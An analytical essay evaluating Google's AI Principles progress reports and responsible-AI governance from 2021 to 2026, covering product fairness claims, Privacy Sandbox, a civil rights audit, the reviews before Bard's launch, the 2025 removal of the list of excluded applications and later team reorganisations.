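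The case against seems stronger on the evidence Google gave. In the 2021 report, Google made only one specific claim for GSPMD, that the time to prepare a program stays constant as the number of processors grows. That is useful to engineers, but it isn't evidence about energy or harm. Google would have made a much better argument by giving figures for the electricity saved on the same model.

### Training and workshops

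Google's figures for staff training grew quickly:

| Programme | 2020 report | 2021 report | July 2022 post |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Principles courses | Over 10,000 people | Over 19,000 people | Over 32,000 people |
| Online puzzles | None given | Over 6,000 people | Over 13,000 people |
| Moral Imagination workshop | None given | 15 teams | 23 teams, 248 people |
| ProFair | None given | Over 70 advisers in 40 offices | Consultations up 100% in a year |

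Alphabet reported about 156,500 employees at the end of 2021, so the 19,000 who had taken a course in the first two years were equal to about 12% of its workforce. The comparison is rough because Alphabet includes companies other than Google and some of those trained had probably left. The share among people who build AI may have been much higher, since the courses were popular with engineers, researchers and product managers, but Google did not publish a breakdown. The training also varied in depth, and the online version of the main course in 2020 took an hour.

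In the Moral Imagination workshop, held over two days by live video, facilitators took a product team through the ethical implications of something it was working on and asked its members to consider the project from other people's points of view. The pilot included 15 teams of 6 to 15 people, or between 90 and 225 employees in total. Google said that feedback was positive and that it would expand the workshop in 2022. By July it had added eight teams.

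Positive feedback shows that people liked the workshop, but not that they built anything differently afterwards. In the July 2022 post, Google said the workshops had led to "deeper, ongoing AI ethics consultations on product development". This is closer to evidence that the workshops affected products, though Google did not name one that changed. The puzzles were meant to test how well employees remembered the principles, but neither document gives the scores.

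ProFair, Google's programme for testing products for unfair treatment, is more clearly linked to products. Before Google launched Style AI, a shopping feature, in countries such as India and Brazil, ProFair held local focus groups that helped the team find more varied images and clothing. Google also said that teams at YouTube, Meet, Translate and Lookout had improved projects after consulting ProFair, but it did not describe the improvements. It later said that consultations had doubled, which is hard to interpret without the starting number.

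### Real Tone and DermAssist

Cameras and image software have often worked less well for people with darker skin. Google responded in 2021 with Real Tone, a set of changes to the camera on its Pixel 6 phones. The company worked with photographers and film-makers known for their portraits of people of colour, and added many more of these portraits to the images it uses to train its camera models. It said this improved face detection, exposure and automatic editing for people with darker skin.

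These steps are plausible, because a model trained mostly on light-skinned faces has less chance to learn about other faces. But the 2021 report describes how Google made the changes and gives no measurements of their effect, such as how often the camera missed a face before and after. Google could have applied its own method from Fairness Indicators and published the error rate for each range of skin tones.

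Measuring this requires a good scale of skin tones. In the 2021 report, Google promised to work on "more inclusive measures". By July 2022 it had released the Monk Skin Tone Scale, developed by the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk, and said that Pixel, Photos and Image Search were using it.

Google was more open about the limits of DermAssist, a tool that helps people understand skin conditions. Early experiments showed that it performed well across self-reported ethnicities, but Google said it needed to do more work to understand the results for the darkest and lightest skin. People of the same ethnicity can have very different skin tones, so a good average for each ethnicity could hide poor results for very dark or very light skin.

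Google deserves credit for publishing this, one of the few specific weaknesses the report admits. However, Google also wrote that it had already launched the tool. It did not explain why the remaining uncertainty was acceptable in a health product, what it told users about that uncertainty, or whether the Health Ethics Committee had considered the question.

### FLoC and the end of Privacy Sandbox

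The report's product claim about online advertising has held up worst. Advertisers have long tracked people across websites with third-party cookies, small files that a company other than the site's owner stores in the browser. Privacy Sandbox was Google's project to replace them. In the report, Google highlighted one proposal, Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC), which would group people with similar browsing habits so that advertisers could target a group without tracking its members individually.

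Google called this "a work in progress" and presented it as an improvement in privacy. But Fortune (2024) reported that digital rights campaigners thought FLoC would worsen discrimination and predatory targeting. Advertisers can exploit a group of people, such as those in debt, without knowing their names. This objection concerns the AI Principle on unfair bias, which Google did not discuss in connection with FLoC. Researchers also cast doubt on the privacy benefit by showing that the group identifiers could help companies link a person's activity across websites.

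Google dropped FLoC in early 2022, soon after the report. Under its replacement, Topics, the browser inferred a few broad interests from someone's recent browsing history and shared some of them with advertisers, occasionally adding a random one. Researchers found that companies could still sometimes identify people by collecting their topics over time. The UK's competition regulator objected that Google's wider plan to remove third-party cookies was anticompetitive, and Google repeatedly delayed the removal. In July 2024, it decided to keep the cookies.

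On 17 October 2025, Chavez (2025) announced in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* that Google would retire Topics and most other Privacy Sandbox technologies, citing "low levels of adoption". AdExchanger reported that the UK regulator released Google from its Privacy Sandbox commitments at the same time.

An independent study supports Google's explanation. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) checked 10,000 popular websites every week for six months and found that use of most of the technologies was already falling before Google's announcement, and that only a few companies had used them much. Half the sites did use one part of Privacy Sandbox, a type of cookie that a company cannot read across different websites. But 75% still used ordinary third-party cookies, which Privacy Sandbox was supposed to replace.

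## Outside responses, and what happened to the arrangements after 2021

Journalists, rights groups and academics seem not to have published any assessment of the 2021 report. Many people criticised Google's AI ethics in those years, but they were responding to the departures of Gebru and Mitchell, and later to the chatbot Bard. Investors did not address the report either. The closest shareholder document, Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *AI Principles and Board Oversight* (2024), proposes making a committee of Alphabet's board explicitly responsible for AI. Its sponsors were concerned about how the board resolved conflicts between the AI Principles and the company's financial goals, a general question about oversight.

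Later reports got slightly more attention. The OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI has an entry for the 2022 report, *Google 2022 AI Principles Progress Update*, but it repeats Google's own description. When the 2026 report came out, Szczepanski (2026) wrote in *Gemini* that Google was largely trying to reassure users and policymakers, and noted that it took no explicit position on copyright. PC Gamer's *The AI era is no longer a distant promise* was more sceptical, citing the many AI models that companies had released with few guardrails and restricted afterwards.

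### The civil rights audit

The closest thing to an outside review of the 2021 arrangements is WilmerHale's *Report On Google Civil Rights Audit* (2023). Alphabet hired the law firm in September 2021, a few months before Google finished the 2021 report. Its lawyers interviewed more than 200 employees, read internal policies and consulted over a dozen civil rights organisations and other outside groups. Most of the audit is about hiring, content moderation and advertising, and the part on AI is less than two pages long.

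The auditors called the AI Principles "important guideposts" and recommended that Google keep building a "mature, sustainable governance framework" to find and fix civil rights problems in all its AI products. They said the central teams should be able to extend their work across the company, and product teams should learn to recognise risks and pass on difficult cases. These recommendations suggest that the reviews did not yet cover everything, which fits the evidence that most teams could choose whether to request one. The auditors did not describe any individual review, say how many there had been, or assess whether any decision was right.

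WilmerHale described the audit as voluntary, but Reuters' *Civil rights audit at Google proposes better tackling of hate speech, misinformation* (2023) reported that it followed pressure from advocates. According to a Washington Post article that Entireweb republished, Democratic lawmakers and civil rights leaders had called for an independent auditor in 2021. In a statement opposing a shareholder proposal for a racial equity audit, Google first disclosed that it had retained a WilmerHale lawyer. Alphabet chose the auditors, who worked closely with its in-house lawyers and left confidential and privileged material out of the published version. The audit is therefore better evidence of what Google still had to build than of how well its reviews worked.

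### Research staff and the review of papers

Former employees described the research side less favourably. In May 2021, Marian Croak announced that Google would double its AI ethics research staff to 200, but she didn't say by when. In the 2021 report, Google wrote that her organisation, Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology, "is growing to 200 experts".

Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* reported that Google declined to give a headcount, a budget or a timeline. Alex Hanna, a research scientist who had left the Ethical AI team in February 2022, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Croak replied that Google was "continuing to grow our teams" and increasing its investment. Both statements could be true if the organisation had grown but was still well short of 200. In July 2022 Google gave a figure of more than 200 full-time employees, but this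 covered the whole company, so it does not show whether the organisation had doubled.

Google's claim to have merged "dozens" of teams is also in doubt, because Tulsee Doshi, the organisation's head of product, told Tech Brew that it had started as five or six teams. Google may have counted small groups within those teams, but it did not list them. Doshi thought the merger had helped, because a single leadership could set common goals and build tools to automate more of the work of producing model cards and data cards. Hanna said that the organisation's remit had not expanded.

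The organisation had limited influence on products. Blake Lemoine, an engineer there whom Google had just put on paid leave, said that departments such as Search and Ads did not have to get its ethics reviews, so his colleagues had to persuade them that ethical changes would improve the product. He said YouTube and Safe Search were exceptions that sought out reviews, and he still believed Google was "heading in the right direction".

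Hanna did not find the updated review of research papers consistent either. She called it "arbitrary" and said the response to a paper varied greatly depending on the reviewer. Google declined to tell Tech Brew whether it had made any changes yet. That is strange because the company had already announced the changes in the 2021 report, so confirming them would have revealed nothing new.

Complaints continued the following year. Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) draws on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former employees. One of them, the research scientist El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, had co-written a paper arguing that large AI models cannot be both robust and private. Google questioned his taking part under the company's name, so he published under his academic affiliation. He left Google in February 2023. *Google shared AI knowledge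 with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, from the same period, reports that other researchers left because of restrictions on publishing. These accounts come from people who were unhappy enough to leave, but Google published nothing about the new process that contradicts them.

### What the 2022 report added

The 2022 report is much more informative about reviews. It has full case studies, including one on Imagen and Parti, two models that generate images from written descriptions. Reviewers worried about deepfakes, violent or pornographic images of people, and stereotypes, so Google at first blocked the models from generating any images of people, even for employees testing them.

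The testers complained, partly because competitors' models could draw people. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces and checked whether existing software could detect the photorealistic ones. The software worked well, and Google relaxed the rule to allow people as long as no face looked like a photograph. The new rule reduced the risk of deepfakes but did not address stereotypes. Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western ideas of gender, and Google decided not to release it. In this case, reviewers and researchers changed a restriction after a test, which none of the short examples in the 2021 report describes.

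A second case concerns a dataset for measuring gender errors in translation, apparently the Translate dataset that Google had listed in 2021 without describing a review. Spanish often leaves out the pronoun, so a system translating into English has to work out from earlier sentences whether to write "he" or "she". The researchers used Wikipedia biographies, where the subject's gender is known, and found that models that used the surrounding text made 67% fewer gender errors. Reviewers examined the choice of biographies and recommended publishing a data card.

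Google also adopted a new risk framework, in which reviewers multiply the size of a possible harm by its likelihood and frequency. They start with inherent risk, meaning the risk before any safeguards, and then match each risk to a remedy. In an invented example, an insulting chatbot answer counts as 2 units of harm and a dangerous medical answer as 50. If the first occurs once in 100 answers and the second once in 10,000, a million answers produce 20,000 units of harm from insults and 5,000 from medical advice. The insults rank higher, but scoring the medical answer at 500 would reverse the order. The results depend heavily on such judgements, and Google was still working on clearer standards for how much risk is acceptable. Reviewers also had to consider the harm of not launching a product, such as patients going without a diagnostic tool.

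Third, Google added guidelines that specified the norms behind the exclusion on surveillance. With help from the nonprofit BSR, it settled on legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality as minimum requirements. A reviewer considers what the technology will be used for, then who will use it, and then which safeguards would help, such as a contract that requires the customer to blur faces. Google used the guidelines to approve Dynamic World, a dataset that tracks land use from satellite images.

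### Language models from LaMDA to Bard

The 2022 report is also the best evidence that Google at first followed the ATRC's 2021 ruling that large language models needed a full review before launch. Google put LaMDA through eleven reviews and let the public try it only through AI Test Kitchen, a site for experimental applications. Google said it was being careful because of concerns about fairness, factual errors and people mistaking the system for a person.

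OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google's leaders declared a "code red" the next month. Bloomberg reported that Gennai then told the Responsible Innovation team that it might have to compromise to speed up releases. Google scores products' readiness in several categories. Products would still need 100% on child safety, but Gennai said "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough on fairness.

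One employee who tested Bard before its release reported that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another reported that its scuba-diving advice could cause serious injury or death. In March 2023 two of Google's AI reviewers tried to stop the launch, according to a New York Times article that Picciano quoted in *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!* A copy of the article on Communications Today cites sources who said that Gennai removed the reviewers' recommendation from their document and played down the severity of the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

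Gennai disputed this account. She told the Times that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and added more risks and harms. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with guardrails and disclaimers. The group she described matches the ATRC, though she did not name it. Some employees thought Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* reports that the Responsible Innovation team and its research counterpart had drawn up about 20 policy priorities for Bard.

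On the available evidence, Google complied with the literal terms of the 2021 ruling. Reviewers assessed Bard before the launch, and the ruling did not require their approval. Sending the case to senior executives was also consistent with the procedure Google published in July 2022, under which the ATRC made the final decision on applications affecting several products.

Gennai's explanation for removing the recommendation is weak. She told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. But Google's published procedure included that judgement, and "non-approval" was one of the three possible results of a review. If reviewers can't make that judgement about a product called an experiment, a full review only gives executives a list of risks to consider. Both sides agree that she edited the document, but without the two versions,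 outsiders can't tell whether she made it more accurate or less alarming.

Google later extended the ruling, saying in its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* that it reviewed all generative AI projects, meaning those that produce text, images or other content. Employees had told Bloomberg in April 2023 that reviews were "almost entirely voluntary" outside research papers and Google Cloud, so either the policy changed during the year or Google and the employees meant different things by "review". Google also said the number of reviews had more than doubled from the year before, which makes its earlier claim of "thousands" since 2019 even harder to explain.

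### The 2025 rewriting of the AI Principles

The 2023 report still listed the four kinds of application Google would not pursue, with a note that "this list may evolve". In February 2025 the company removed the list and replaced the seven objectives with three tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress.

Google's *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work* (2025) gives several reasons. AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people used. Governments and bodies such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had published common frameworks, which companies could now follow. There was also a global competition for leadership in AI. Google believed that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should help "support national security".

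Parts of the old list remain in weaker form. Google said it would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and would assess whether the benefits of specific work substantially outweigh the risks. The announcement does not mention weapons or surveillance. Google had spent 2022 working out how to apply the surveillance exclusion, published the results, and dropped the exclusion just over two years later.

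The first two reasons do not justify removing the list. The weapons exclusion applied to a technology's principal purpose, so it did not stop Google from offering general-purpose AI. Risk frameworks help a company manage the projects it takes on without specifying which ones it should refuse. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) follows a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose four functions are to govern, map, measure and manage risk. Only the third reason, national security, directly concerns weapons.

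The main objection to the change is that it removed a fixed standard. Employees or outsiders could compare a military project with the old list and argue that Google had broken its word, as the Maven protesters had wanted to do. It is much harder to show that a company has weighed benefits and risks wrongly, especially when it does so in private. In Google's defence, the old exclusions were loosely worded and had always allowed some military work, so the practical change may be smaller than the change in the text, depending on which contracts Google goes on to accept.

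### Where the reviewers went

Google moved its reviewers several times while it was changing the rules. In 2022 it expanded the Responsible Innovation team and put it in the company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity, which it called "a milestone moment". *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reported that Gennai left and Google broke up the team in January 2024. Best of AI's summary of that article, *Google splits up its responsible AI team*, says the team had about 30 people. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* says 90% of them went to the trust and safety team. A spokesperson quoted in Sumability's *Google Restructures AI Ethics Team, Future Uncertain* said this would bring the work "to the center of trust and safety efforts". Some employees had not heard who would handle future reviews.

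The yearly reports describe a different structure each time, most recently in Google's *Progress Report* (2026):

| Report | Who checked projects | Who made the final or hardest decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Specialists in product teams, the Responsible Innovation team and specialised committees | The ATRC |
| 2023 | First-line reviews within company-wide risk management, and AI Principles reviews | Senior managers |
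| 2025 | Teams working to set requirements for models and for applications | "Executive reviewers" with expertise in responsible AI |
| 2026 | Central expert risk reviews and several forums for applications | For models, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum |

The newer arrangements cover more of a product's life, with monitoring after launch and separate requirements for models and applications. They also involve more outsiders. In its 2025 report, Google said its Gemini app, Cloud and Workspace had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. For Gemini 3, a later model, Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from independent evaluators such as Apollo Research. Google had described nothing comparable for a language model in 2021.

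A forum inside Google DeepMind, the division that builds Google's AI models, now decides whether to approve them. Google also set up an AGI Futures Council, which includes members of Alphabet's board, to consider artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people across most tasks). The council makes recommendations on long-term risks and opportunities but does not decide on launches. It involves board members more closely in AI policy, but does not give them the formal responsibility for the AI Principles that the shareholders had proposed in 2024.

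Another reorganisation followed in August 2026. Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) described a major restructuring of Google DeepMind after delays to its models and several prominent departures. Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that an AI responsibility team of about 90 people would leave DeepMind in early September and join global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team assesses the risks of Gemini, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026).

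The plan caused concern inside Google that the team would become less independent and less able to spot dangers in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also mentions fears about the team's access. Moving risk assessors out of the division whose models they assess has some merit, since its managers want to release those models. But global affairs has its own interest in telling governments that the models are safe, and assessors who work further from the developers may learn about problems later. The effect of the move depends largely on whether the team can still see models early and whether anyone at DeepMind has to act on its findings.
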